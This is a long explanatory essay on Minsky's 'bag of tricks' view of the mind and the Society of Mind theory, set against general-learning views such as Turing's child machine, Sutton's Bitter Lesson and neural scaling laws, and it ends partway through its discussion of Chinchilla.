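# Minsky's "bag of tricks" view of the brain, and whether AI progress is the replication of separate capabilities

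## What the "bag of tricks" claim says

The "bag of tricks" view of the mind holds that human intelligence comes from many different mechanisms working together, not from one underlying principle. Its best-known advocate was Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), an American cognitive and computer scientist who founded the artificial intelligence project at MIT. Minsky told the physicist and writer Jeremy Bernstein that physics emerges from a few beautiful principles, but intelligence comes from perhaps a hundred fundamentally different mechanisms, which "have to interact just right." He added that even if understanding them took only four years, unscrambling the whole thing might take four hundred.

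Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Marvin Minsky* places the remark on page 44 of Bernstein's *Science Observed* (1982). Bernstein had also profiled Minsky in The New Yorker in December 1981. The quote collection cites that profile for several of Minsky's other sayings but cites only the book for this one, so 1982 is the safer date.

### Where the phrase comes from

Minsky apparently did not choose the label "bag of tricks" for his view. He came close to it in "Intelligence and Resourcefulness", a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), where he asked what magical trick makes people intelligent and answered, "The trick is that there is no trick." He attributed the power of intelligence to the diversity of people's imperfect methods, some of which the species evolved and some of which each person develops alone. Today in Science History also quotes him as saying "I bet the human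 brain is a kludge". A kludge is a clumsy assembly of parts that works anyway.

The "bag of tricks" label fits that picture, except that it suggests a loose collection, and Minsky thought the arrangement of the tricks mattered a great deal. In an interview that the science journalist John Horgan recalled in Scientific American's *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)*, Minsky said the brain has more or less solved the problem of how to organise different methods to get results when each of them fails "pretty often".

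The language of tricks also has a history in the study of vision, where the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran may have been the first to use the phrase "bag of tricks". His *The neurobiology of perception* (1985) is a plausible but unconfirmed source. In its summary of his article *The Perception of Apparent Motion*, Scientific American similarly writes that the visual system resolves ambiguous motion by applying "some tricks".

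Churchland, Ramachandran and Sejnowski's *A Critique of Pure Vision* describes a 1983 experiment that illustrates what such a trick might be. Ramachandran ran it with the psychologist Stuart Anstis. A screen rapidly alternates between two arrays of dots, and each dot in the first array could equally well have jumped sideways or up and down to reach a dot in the second. Viewers see all the dots jump sideways or all of them jump up and down, never a mixture. If the visual system settled each dot's direction separately, they would see a mixture at least sometimes. A rule along the lines of "things in view move together" would produce this result. Such a rule takes little computation and is usually right, but it doesn't help in recognising a voice.

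*Review of "Visual Intelligence"* (2005), a blog post about a book by the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman, used "bag of tricks" for Hoffman's view that nearly all people come equipped with the same set of visual rules. The reviewer contrasted this with *On Intelligence*, in which the engineer Jeff Hawkins argued that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts out close to blank, with no such tricks, and that each part of it looks for predictable patterns in whatever input it gets.

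### Three claims under one label

People who invoke the bag of tricks can mean three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

- The brain claim: the brain consists of many specialised mechanisms, or tricks, each of which solves one kind of problem and does little for others.
- The engineering claim: builders must give a machine each capability separately. A capability is something a system can do, such as recognising objects, whatever mechanism does it.
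- The forecasting claim: an analyst can estimate when artificial general intelligence will arrive by listing the capabilities it needs, crossing off those that machines already have, and timing the rest.

The engineering and forecasting claims together make up the decomposition view, which holds that intelligence divides into capabilities that people can build and count one at a time. Minsky plainly held the brain claim and came close to the engineering claim. In a 1990 essay whose title ends "Neat vs. Scruffy", he urged his field to stop looking for a unifying principle and to build systems from diverse components, each with its own justification. Some components would be symbolic, using explicit rules and symbols, and others connectionist, using networks of simple units. The forecasting claim goes further than either of these positions.

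Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, require it to match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task, and note that academics have not agreed on what would qualify. The definition affects forecasts based on counting capabilities, because requiring "any task" delays AGI until the last capability is replicated, while requiring "most" cognitive work allows a few to remain unsolved.

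The engineering claim can be false even if the brain claim is true, and the large language model is the obvious example. It is a kind of neural network, a program built from many simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training adjusts those strengths over a great many examples to bring the network's outputs closer to the ones its builders want. Developers train a large language model to predict text, and usually train it further to follow instructions and to reason. The same network can then translate, write computer code and summarise a contract. It may well contain many tricks, but no engineer installed them one by one. Evolution is a partial precedent, since a single process of variation and selection produced every mechanism in the brain.

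Minsky had considered a route like this and decided against it. In 1951 he and a fellow student, Dean Edmonds, built a learning machine out of three hundred vacuum tubes, in which simulated rats found their way through a maze. Decades later, students were still writing to ask why he did not build a nervous system that would create intelligence spontaneously. Today in Science History quotes his answer from the New Yorker profile: this was either a bad idea or one that would take "thousands or millions of neurons", and he could not afford such a machine. His preference for building in pieces therefore rested partly on the price of hardware, which has fallen enormously since.

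The forecasting claim can fail even if the other two are true, because the capabilities on a list need not be equally hard to replicate. A list made in 1961 might have included both doing freshman calculus and recognising spoken words. That year, Minsky's student James Slagle completed a calculus program, SAINT. He gave it twenty-six standard integrals and eighteen simple methods. The program searched for a method that fitted the problem, and broke the problem into easier ones when none did. It solved 84 of 86 test integrals at about the speed of an MIT freshman. Twenty years later, no machine could recognise arbitrary words in ordinary speech, which small children do without instruction. A forecast that assumed speech would take as long as calculus would have been wrong by decades.

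Counting the brain's mechanisms also requires clear boundaries between them, and these may not exist. Churchland and colleagues report a second demonstration, from unpublished observations by Ramachandran and others. When a dot blinks on and off beside a shaded square, viewers see a blinking dot. If the experimenters add a tone in the left ear as the dot comes on and another in the right ear as it goes off, viewers see the dot slide behind the square. This could count as a trick of vision, a trick of hearing, or a third trick that joins them, and the total depends on which is chosen. Minsky's own condition that the mechanisms "interact just right" adds to the problem, because a list of mechanisms leaves out the work of fitting them together.

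Minsky's numbers varied with what he was counting. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence*, recalls that in 1961 Minsky divided artificial intelligence research into five areas: search, three ways of controlling search (pattern recognition, learning and planning), and induction. Minsky began using the figure of a hundred two decades later, and he used it again for kinds of architecture in the brain in *Minds Are Simply What Brains Do*, an essay on the Leadership University site. In *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, a 1998 interview with Edge, he assigned 40 or 50 mechanisms to consciousness alone. In an interview transcribed on organism.earth, he spoke of "many hundreds of different kinds of computers". In a recording for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed interviews, he complained of psychologists who wanted three principles of learning "rather than three or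 four hundred", and said that the index of a big neurology book lists perhaps 200 or more parts of the brain.

These figures variously count research problems, mechanisms, principles, and anatomical parts. Minsky seems to have meant "a great many, and of different kinds" each time. That is enough to argue against a single principle, but not to estimate a timeline for AI progress.

### Matching a capability and matching the brain

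Replicating a capability means matching human performance at it, whether or not the system uses the brain's mechanism. Researchers usually check for a match with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. They can use it to compare systems with each other and with people. A benchmark score depends only on the system's answers, not on how it reached them.

Chess is the standard example. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described the scheme that most later chess programs adapted. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores each position at the end of that search on such things as material and the king's safety, and picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent replies as well as possible. It needs the depth limit and the scoring rule because it cannot search to the end of the game. There are about $10^{120}$ possibilities, and a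 computer that examined one every billionth of a second would need about $10^{111}$ seconds, while the universe is only about $10^{17}$ seconds old.

A human master instead takes in the structure of a position more or less at a glance, then analyses three or four candidate moves, some of them very deeply. By 1981 the best program, Belle, played better than about 95 per cent of American tournament players without anything like that glance. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which also relied on search, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Engineers had replicated the capability, but psychologists had still not settled how masters see a chessboard.

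Minsky's figure of four hundred years is for understanding the mechanisms of intelligence. A forecaster of AGI needs to know how long it will take to match what people can do, and chess programmers matched human players before anyone understood the brain. Even a reader who accepts the hundred mechanisms and the four centuries can't derive a date for AGI from them alone.

A machine can also match a human capability with a much narrower mechanism than people use. A chess master who understands a position at a glance is probably using perception and memory that also help with recognising faces or finding the way home. The search used by Belle, a chess computer, could only play chess. A forecaster can therefore be right to cross chess off the list and still learn very little about how soon related capabilities will follow, because that depends on whether the machine's mechanism was a trick or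 something more general.

The main positions divide on this point. Minsky and those who follow him hold that intelligence needs many mechanisms, so progress means building many different things and getting them to work together. Their sharpest opponents favor one general learning method, in which a system acquires many capabilities from data or experience through a single training procedure. For them, the number of capabilities hardly matters, because nobody has to build each one separately. Others accept the general learner but think it lacks some functions it needs, such as lasting memory. They also have a list of parts to build, though it is much shorter than Minsky's.

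## Minsky's case for many mechanisms

Minsky's theory came out of his work on a robot. In the late 1960s he, the mathematician Seymour Papert and their students at MIT connected a camera and a mechanical hand to a computer and worked on getting it to copy structures made of children's building blocks. Progress was slow. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972*, an application to the US defence department's research agency, the laboratory recalled how proud it had been when the computer could see a single well-lit cube, free of shadows, well enough to add it to a tower.

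In *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003), Push Singh, a younger colleague of Minsky's at MIT, traces the theory to this project. He reports that the robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone. It also needed knowledge such as which objects were likely to be in view, and the group ended up writing hundreds of small programs. Minsky and Papert concluded that no single method was enough, even for toy blocks. They started a book together in the mid-1970s but gave it up because the ideas were not ready. Minsky finished it alone as *The Society of Mind* (1986) and reworked the theory in *The Emotion Machine* (2006).

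### Builder and its parts

In the 1986 book, Minsky's example is a child playing with blocks instead of a robot. He calls the processes in the child's mind agents, and in the *Prologue* he stipulates that each can do only some simple thing "that needs no mind or thought at all". In *The World of Blocks* he follows an agent named Builder, which specializes in making towers.

Builder cannot make a tower by itself, so it switches on other agents, including Add, which puts one more block on top. That is still too big a job for one agent, so Add relies on Find, which picks out a block, and Get, which fetches it. Another agent, See, has to recognise a block in any colour or light, even when something partly hides it. Grasp has to take hold of the block, and Move has to steer the arm to the tower without knocking the top off or hitting the child in the face.

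Each of these could do its own job perfectly and the tower could still fall, because Find might pick out the block holding it up and Grasp might take that block. To avoid this, Find has to choose blocks according to Builder's current goal, which is harder than just finding blocks.

Minsky calls the same machinery an "agency" or an "agent" depending on whether an observer looks at it from outside or inside. From outside, Builder and everything it switches on seem to know how to make towers, and he calls that whole an agency. Inside are a few switches turning each other on and off, none of which contains any knowledge of towers, and at that level Builder is only an agent. Similarly, a driver treats a steering wheel as an agency that turns the car, while a mechanic treats it as an agent, one part in a chain of shafts, gears and rods.

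Minsky also required that no agent be intelligent itself, to keep the explanation from being circular. A theory that explained intelligence with smaller intelligences would resemble the nineteenth-century chess "machine" with a man hidden inside. If an agent's job turns out to be complicated, the theorist has to replace that agent with a group of simpler ones. The rule is sound, but it leaves much of the explanation still to be done. For example, the story of Builder covers seeing with the single word "See", but the MIT group needed years to make it work on cubes.

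### Managers, censors and critics

The phrase "bag of tricks" describes only part of Minsky's theory, because much of the machinery in *The Society of Mind* exists to choose among tricks, stop them, and record which ones worked well together.

K-lines, short for "knowledge-lines", do the recording. When a person solves a problem, a K-line connects to the agents that were active at the time, and activating it later puts the mind back into roughly the same state. Minsky took an analogy for this from one of his students. If someone covers their hands in red paint before mending a bicycle, every tool they use will carry a red mark, and next time they can pick up the red ones. Singh adds that a K-line captures the false starts and surprises along the way, which the finished solution leaves out.

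K-lines also help agents communicate. Agents that do different jobs store information in different forms, and the simpler two agents are, the less likely it is that anything in one corresponds to anything in the other. A K-line avoids this problem because it carries no message to translate. In Minsky's example, recognising an apple switches on one line that runs to many agencies, and each responds with its own kind of information, such as a colour, a taste or a price.

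Minsky's censors and suppressors prevent bad actions. A suppressor blocks an action when it is about to happen, while a censor acts earlier and blocks the train of thought that usually leads to it. Minsky called this knowledge negative expertise and suggested that it might make up most of what people know. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness* he marvels that someone can go through a whole life without sticking a fork in an eye or leaving by the window instead of the door. Such competence is hard to include in a list or count of capabilities because it produces no action to observe when it works.

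Papert's principle holds that some of the most crucial steps in mental growth come from new "administrative ways to use what one already knows", not only from new skills. Minsky illustrated it with an experiment by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. A child watches an adult pour water from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one. Most five-year-olds say there is now more water, while most seven-year-olds say the amount is the same. On Minsky's account, the younger child already has the agents needed for the right answer: one compares heights, another compares widths, and another keeps track of whether anyone added water. But at five, the height comparison overrides the others. The older child has acquired a manager that groups height and width under appearance. Because the water is now higher but narrower, the two comparisons conflict, so the manager ignores both and the answer comes from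 the agent that keeps track of whether anyone added water.

Minsky called this last step the principle of non-compromise. When two agents conflict, a manager brings in a third rather than averaging them, because the conflict suggests that neither is much use here.

*The Emotion Machine* focuses on the managers. A critic recognises a type of trouble, and a selector switches on a whole set of mental resources, which Minsky calls a way to think. If a problem looks familiar, a critic may trigger reasoning by analogy with an old one. If it looks too hard, another may trigger an attempt to split it up, and if everything has failed, another may prompt the person to ask for help. Minsky treats emotions as ways to think too. Anger, for instance, switches off some caution and long-range planning and speeds up the rest. Singh, writing three years before the book came out, describes selectors as K-lines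 with a larger role, since each one sets goals, forms of knowledge and strategies together. He also lists six levels of mental activity, from "reactive" up to "self-ideals", each of which deals with problems in the levels beneath it.

By then, engineers had built something close to a literal bag of tricks, and Minsky thought it had failed. Rule-based systems store knowledge as statements like "if this, then do that", and when a system makes a mistake, the programmer adds another rule. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, says that this works quite well at first, but that as the rules accumulate, each new one is more likely to interact with the others in unexpected ways. The number of pairs that might interfere grows faster than the number of rules, since $n$ rules form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten rules and 4,950 for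 a hundred.

His remedy was to build managers that determine when each method applies. The Academy of Achievement's biography of Minsky sums up his theory as the managed interaction of diverse agents, whereas the phrase "bag of tricks" describes only the agents.

### Evolution, representation and recovery

Minsky argued that evolution mostly adds parts to a brain that already works, because an animal has to stay alive in every generation. An engineer, by contrast, can throw away an old design after finding a better one. Minsky described the brain's functions as the work of thousands of specialised subsystems, produced over hundreds of millions of years. Horgan, in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, quotes him as saying that many of the brain's layers evolved "to correct bugs" or to adapt older parts to the problems of thinking. Minsky accused his colleagues of "physics envy",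 the wish to reduce all these mechanisms to a few formulas.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes this argument at book length in *Kluge* (2008), whose title is another spelling of Minsky's word for the brain. Marcus borrows a comparison from the neuroscientist John Allman, who had visited a power station that could never shut down for a refit. Its engineers had added each generation of control equipment on top of the last, and all of it was still running. Human memory is one of Marcus's main examples. A computer fetches an item from a known address, while people retrieve memories by cues and context, which is fast but makes them confuse similar occasions.

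Marcus and Minsky agree about the brain's evolutionary history but interpret it differently. Marcus sees its clumsiness as largely a drawback, and thinks an unconstrained designer could do better. Minsky thinks the brain's power comes from the variety of its mechanisms. If Marcus is right, the evolutionary argument supports the claim about the brain but gives very little support to the claim about engineering, because engineers don't have to build on the anatomy of a fish, as evolution did.

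Minsky therefore needed an argument that also applies to machines, and he based it on representation, the form in which a system stores what it knows. When students asked him which form was best, he at first said that the field needed more research, and later that really hard problems would need several at once. On his account, a listener who hears "Mary gave Jack the book" forms a picture of the scene, a sense of what handing over a book feels like, a script for how giving usually goes, and assumptions about why Mary did it and what Jack will do next. Each of these lets the listener answer questions that the others cannot.

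A small example from logic in the 1990 essay makes the point more exactly. Let $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ be four statements, let $\lor$ mean "or", and let letters side by side mean that all of them are true. Now compare:

$$A \lor B \lor C \lor D$$
$$AB \lor AC \lor AD \lor BC \lor BD \lor CD$$
$$ABC \lor ABD \lor ACD \lor BCD$$

A program that judged similarity by counting terms or matching symbols would find little in common between the three expressions. But they mean that at least one, at least two, and at least three of the four statements are true. If we write $S(n)$ for "at least $n$ of the four are true", they become $S(1)$, $S(2)$ and $S(3)$, which are obviously closely related. The new notation makes a useful similarity easy to detect without changing any fact about the statements. For some other purpose, a different notation would be better. Minsky also gives an everyday example: two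 armchairs of the same shape are equally good for sitting in but very different to someone who has to carry one upstairs.

Minsky once presented the same idea in a rough chart that sorted problems by how many causes they have and how large each cause's effect is. Problems with a few large causes suit symbolic logic, and problems with many small ones suit statistics. He labeled problems with many large causes "intractable" and advised looking for a better representation.

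This is probably the best of his arguments, because it depends on the problems and not on the history of the brain. Its weak point is that Minsky, in 1990, assumed a builder chooses the representations, and he considered the neural networks of his day too uniform to develop and manage several. But a single training procedure might produce many representations inside one network.

Minsky's remaining argument is that no method of commonsense reasoning always works, so a mind that relied on a single method would have no alternative when that method failed. Horgan gives Minsky's example of a television that won't switch on. The owner first checks the plug. If the plug is fine, the owner can stop treating the fault as an electronics problem and look for somebody who repairs televisions, which is a social problem and requires quite different skills. *Intelligence and Resourcefulness* describes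 a longer series of fallbacks. A person can try another method of the same kind, then move up a level and change strategy, then return to an earlier version of an agency that has failed, and finally switch to a different family of agencies.

Suppose that each of three methods fails on one problem in five. If their failures are independent, all three fail together on only one problem in 125 ($0.2^3 = 0.008$). But if they all fail on the same problems, having three is no better than having one. Extra methods help only to the extent that their weaknesses differ, which is presumably why Minsky wanted the methods to differ in kind. The benefit also depends on the mind noticing when a method has failed. Without critics to detect failures, a person would keep the first answer, right or wrong, and never try the other methods.

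### Evolved modules

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby reached a similar view of the mind from evolutionary biology, comparing it to a Swiss army knife. From the late 1980s onward, they argued that the mind consists largely of modules, parts that are specialised for one function and can fail on their own. They held that natural selection shaped these modules for problems that our hunter-gatherer ancestors faced repeatedly.

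Their theoretical argument is that eating well, choosing a mate and avoiding a predator have different standards of success, and no single measure of error covers them all. A learner that started with no assumptions would not know which outcomes to count as mistakes, and it would have far too many possible actions to try in one lifetime. Natural selection could solve both problems by building in some of the answers.

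Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason invented in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. To check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other", you need to turn over A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Fewer than a quarter of people get it right. In another version, each card stands for a drinker, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult. Most people see at once that they have to check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old, although the logic is the same.

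Familiarity with bars might explain this, so Cosmides invented rules for imaginary tribes, such as one that allowed a man to eat cassava root only if he had a tattoo on his face. People still did well as long as the rule described a benefit that had to be earned. She and Tooby concluded that people have a mechanism that detects cheats but does little for logic in general, which would make it a trick in the full sense.

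Critics accept the result but dispute the proposed mechanism. In 1995, Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto raised performance on rules unrelated to cheating by choosing wording and context that made the rule-breaking case stand out. This suggests that performance depends on general processes of understanding language. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had done much to popularise the idea of modules, objected in 2000 that some process must first decide whether a situation is a social exchange. That process has to consider situations of every kind, so it seems much less specialised than the module it serves.

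Fodor's objection is weaker against Minsky than against Cosmides and Tooby, because Minsky's theory always included managers that direct other agents. Minsky also expected each person to develop many agents through experience, whereas Cosmides and Tooby's modules are common to the whole species.

### Whether general intelligence exists

Some researchers go further and deny that general intelligence exists. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik took this position in 2023. In her view, there are various cognitive abilities, and some work against each other, as when the wide-ranging exploration that makes young children good at learning also makes them bad at getting things done.

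Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, put it more bluntly on a podcast in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that people think of themselves as general, but this is an illusion because human intelligence is highly specialised. One of his examples was chess, where machines beat us easily by using a kind of search that human memory is too small for.

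Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. This follows from the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats all the others when averaged over every possible problem. But he argued that brains are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, and that such a system can in principle learn anything computable. In response to the chess example, he said that people may play imperfectly, but they invented the game, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

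LeCun and Hassabis were partly addressing different questions. LeCun meant how well people perform across all possible tasks, and Hassabis meant what a brain could learn in principle. Answering either question wouldn't tell us how many mechanisms a mind contains, because a hundred specialised processes could together make a machine that can learn anything computable, and a single learning rule could produce a system that is good at only a few tasks.

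LeCun is also an odd ally for Minsky, because he thinks intelligence comes down to one principle, predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan. He takes physics as his model for what a mind should represent, which Minsky warned his colleagues against doing.

Although Hassabis and LeCun disagree about generality, they share some views on today's systems. Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that both had said, in separate remarks, that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. Later in 2026, The Decoder reported that Hassabis placed humanity in the foothills of the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence outruns human control or prediction, while LeCun denied that current language models are intelligent at all. LeCun argued that real intelligence shows when someone solves a new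 problem without any prior training. This is fairly close to what Minsky called resourcefulness, although Minsky would have explained it by a supply of alternative methods.

### A theory without a working system

The usual complaint about *The Society of Mind* is that nobody can run it as a program. The book consists of about 270 one-page ideas, and Singh concedes that Minsky presented the theory in fragments and at several levels of detail, so a programmer has to collect the mechanisms from all over the text. Few people have tried to build much of it. Allen Newell, another founder of artificial intelligence, and his colleagues took the opposite approach with Soar, a system built from the smallest set of basic mechanisms that could support the widest range of thinking. Soar went through a series of working versions, while Minsky's theory had none.

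The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published four reviews of the book in 1991, by Michael Dyer, Matthew Ginsberg, George Reeke and Stephen Smoliar, with a reply by Minsky. The exchange also appears in *Contemplating Minds*, a later collection of the journal's book reviews. Dyer treated the missing detail as work still to be done. According to Singh, he offered several ways to build Minsky's frames, which are structured descriptions with slots to fill in, out of networks of simple units. Minsky's reply ran to 26 pages, nearly as long as the reviews by Dyer, Ginsberg and Reeke combined. In it he explained, among other things, that he had reused the words "agent" and "agency" because English has no standard way to distinguish a machine as seen from outside from its inner workings. This explanation clarifies his terms but does not provide a program that someone could run.

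Minsky had published a more general defence in 1977. He expected other researchers to demand lower-level details, and answered that the details of a theory are beside the point if machines that use it can't think. He said the field lacked good ideas about how a mind is organised overall. By 2004 he had conceded more. In *Revisiting Minsky's Society of Mind in 2025*, an online discussion, a reader recounts telling him that the 1986 book was frustrating because it was hard to see how anyone could implement it. Minsky replied, "Indeed it was," and described *The Emotion Machine* as the result of fifteen years of trying to fix that. The account is second-hand, but it fits the change between the two books.

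Singh answered that Minsky had been ahead of his time. Few researchers in the 1980s and 1990s could comfortably work on learning, language, perception and action together, and the field had split into dozens of specialities. He could point to parts of the theory that worked. A program by Jaime Carbonell, developed directly from the K-line idea, stored the whole search that had led to a solution, including failed branches, and replayed it on similar problems. Robert Hearn used K-lines and several other mechanisms from the book to control a simulated robot.

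"Blackboard" systems came closer to a full society. In these systems, many specialist programs, each with its own methods, read from and write to a shared workspace. The approach worked with a few specialists. Singh reports that nobody had built one with thousands, because most of the programs could not interpret each other's entries, and those that could often came into conflict. Minsky could fairly say that he had predicted this, since he had told people to work on managing the specialists. But he had not solved the problem either, and his theory gave engineers little guidance on how to solve it.

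A more serious complaint is that the theory is hard to test. If a theorist may add another agent whenever one is needed, the theory can accommodate almost any behaviour, and no experiment will count against it. Minsky's claims in the 1990 essay are easier to test. He argues that the versatility we need "can be found only in larger-scale architectures" that manage several types of representation at once, and that no single method will be powerful enough alone. A system that reached broad competence with one uniform kind of representation would refute him. A system that developed several types of representation and its own managers for them, without anyone designing them, would partly refute him, because he also believed that researchers would have to work out how to build those managers.

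## The case for one general learning method

Many researchers reject Minsky's programme because they think builders need to supply only a way of learning.

### Turing's child machine

The proposal is older than the name "artificial intelligence". In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated how long it would take to program a mind by hand. He guessed that a machine would need no more than a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty programmers working at his rate could finish in fifty years ($60 \times 1{,}000 \times 365 \times 50 \approx 1.1$ billion) if none of their work had to be thrown away.

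In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Alan Turing looked for a faster method than writing a whole adult mind as a program by hand. He suggested simulating a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and a lot of blank sheets. An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. This would resemble evolution, but it would be faster because the experimenter could trace a weakness to its cause.

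Turing thought opinions might reasonably differ on how complex the child machine should be, and he was open to building in a complete system of logical inference. He also expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, which is still true of people who train neural networks.

Turing saw a problem with teaching by reward and punishment alone, because each one conveys only about as much information as a yes or no. He therefore wanted the teacher to have a second way to communicate, such as a language for giving instructions. Decades later, developers of large language models arrived at a similar combination, training models first on text and then with rewards.

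### The bitter lesson

Turing had almost no evidence for his proposal. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argued that decades of evidence now consistently supported it. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding actions that lead to success. His short essay reviews the evidence from four fields.

Chess researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov by massive search. They complained that brute force was not a general strategy and that people did not play that way. Go followed a similar pattern about twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search. Sutton says this work proved irrelevant or worse once programs searched at scale and learned which positions were good by playing against themselves.

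In the 1970s, the US defence department's research agency sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states and estimate the probabilities from recordings. The statistical methods won, and neural networks later did better with even less human knowledge. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features similarly replaced methods that looked for edges or other features people had chosen.

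Sutton finds the same sequence each time. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps in the short run. Later the system stops improving, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back. The breakthrough comes from people who scale up computation through search and learning. He attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation. A team has a roughly fixed amount of computation during one research project, so adding knowledge is the obvious way to improve the system. Slightly later, much more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it benefit.

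He draws two lessons. The first is that general methods are powerful if they keep improving as computation grows, and he says search and learning are the two that seem to do so without limit. The second is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe space, objects or other agents and build only the methods that can discover such things.

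Part of that second lesson matches Minsky's view that a mind has no simple description. Minsky concluded from this that engineers must build many different parts, but Sutton concluded that there are far too many for engineers to build.

People often take more from the essay than it establishes. Sutton chose four successes and does not count the fields where the pattern failed. Each winning system also did only one thing. Deep Blue, for example, played chess but could not recognise speech. His cases therefore support using the same kinds of method for many problems, but not the stronger claim that one trained system will acquire many capabilities.

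Rodney Brooks objected in "A Better Lesson" (2019) that people had designed an important piece of knowledge into vision networks. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in a picture, which builds in the assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears. Sutton mentions convolution, so his position allows some built-in structure. He opposes building in the contents, such as a description of a chair.

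### The brain as a universal learner

Sutton's advice to engineers is compatible with Minsky's view of the brain. The software engineer Jacob Cannell rejected that view in his 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He argued, against Cosmides and Tooby's evolved modules, that evolution supplies only a rough architecture, a reward system, the learning machinery and a small library of simple circuits, and that experience produces the rest.

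One of Cannell's arguments is based on the size of the genome. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, or about six billion bits at two bits each. Cannell estimates that the brain has around 100 trillion connections. That leaves about one bit for every 16,000 connections, so genes cannot specify each connection individually. They can only provide recipes for growing large regions, and experience has to determine much of the detailed wiring.

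The arithmetic is sound, but it does not rule out Minsky's hundred mechanisms. A short recipe can produce a specialised circuit, and a hundred such recipes would fit easily into six billion bits. Cannell concedes that such considerations are hard to quantify. He puts more weight on experiments in which one part of the brain takes over the work of another, as when surgeons routed signals from ferrets' eyes into the region that normally handles hearing.

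Cannell's theory also includes something like Minsky's managers. He proposes that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, control which regions pass information to which others. With $N$ regions there are $N^2$ possible routes, and the basal ganglia would learn by reinforcement which of them to open for a given task. On this account, a general learner produces both the many specialised mechanisms people have and whatever coordinates them.

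A reader objected that the same brain regions do the same jobs in almost everyone, and that damage to one of them can remove a single ability, such as recognising faces. Cannell replied that damage to hardware also damages the software it runs, so such injuries fit either theory. This answers the point about injuries but doesn't explain the regular layout. The reader also noted that many mammals show complex behaviour at birth. Cannell answered that animals with small brains and short lives gain less from learning and so rely more on innate circuits, which makes his claim a matter of degree. He also made a much stronger claim, that 99.999 per cent of the adult mind comes from culture, but gave no calculation for that figure.

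Cannell concluded that data determines what a general learner becomes. It becomes a visual system if it is trained on images and a speech recogniser if it is trained on speech. An engineer who wanted another capability would then need different data but could keep the same design.

### Scaling laws

Text turned out to cover many capabilities at once, and between 2020 and 2022 researchers worked out how networks get better at predicting it with scale. They measured loss, a network's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). If the network gave probability $p$ to the token that came next, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$, so a lower loss means better prediction.

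Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that doubling a network's parameters, its adjustable connection strengths, cut its loss, a measure of prediction error, by about 5 per cent when neither data nor computation ran short. The network's shape hardly mattered. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. As the networks improved on web pages that resembled their training data, they also improved in step on books and Wikipedia.

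DeepMind's researchers then revised the recipe. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks and fitted this formula to their losses:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 estimates how unpredictable text is even for a perfect predictor. The second term is the error added by the network's limited size, and the third is the error added by limited training data.

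DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of $1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99$. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with a similar amount of computation, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens). Its predicted loss is $1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94$. This means the typical probability given to the correct token rises from about 13.6 to 14.4 per cent.

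Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. Its developers made this gain by changing the balance between model size and the amount of training data, without working on individual subjects such as law or chemistry.

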